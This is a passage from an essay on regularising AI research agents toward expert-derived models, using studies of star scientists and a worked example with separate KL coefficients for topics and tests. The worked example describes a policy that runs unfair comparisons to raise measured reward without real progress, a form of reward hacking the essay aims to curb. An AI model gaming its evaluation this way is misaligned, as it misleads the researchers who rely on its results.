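Anchored judgment could explain why the new ideas came from outsiders, if people trained around the star kept thinking as the star did, but not why the outsiders waited until the star died. They had trained elsewhere, and the death did not change their training. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a dominant expert can keep other people's ideas from being tried than that imitation limits a scientist's own thinking. For an AI lab, the closer parallel is using one expert-derived model to choose every experiment. Reserving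 some runs for proposals from a differently trained model would address that problem, whatever the value of β.

The newcomers' success does not prove that the stars had held science back. The newcomers' total output did not rise, so their work in the new subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere. In a 2015 working paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long". In the published version, they call the effect on social welfare ambiguous, because a leader's control may help a young field build on shared methods.

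### Anchoring standards more strongly than topics

A lab could give each part of research judgment its own anchor. For a system that chooses a topic and then a way of testing it, the objective could be

expected reward − β₁ × KL(topics) − β₂ × average KL(tests within each topic)

Suppose experts choose a familiar topic 99% of the time and a neglected one 1% of the time. On either topic, they run a fair comparison 90% of the time and an unfair one 10% of the time. The neglected topic earns 0.7 more, and an unfair comparison adds 0.5 to the measured reward without any real progress. The best policy then depends on both coefficients:

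| β₁ (topics) | β₂ (tests) | Chooses neglected topic | Runs unfair comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 92% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 92% | 15% |

With a single coefficient, the lab must either miss the neglected topic or accept many more unfair comparisons. It can avoid both problems by using two coefficients, as long as the expert-derived model can also run a fair comparison on a topic it has rarely seen.

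The studies of scientists suggest that the best candidates for the stronger anchor are habits such as running fair comparisons and repeating noisy experiments, with a weaker anchor on topics and techniques. The laureates said they had inherited standards, and successful students tended to move to new topics. Outsiders who entered a subfield after its star scientist died brought new ideas to old questions, so a strong anchor on every aspect of method could exclude useful techniques. The division between strongly and weakly anchored traits is still a hypothesis, because Ma and colleagues used the prizes students later won to infer what those students had inherited.
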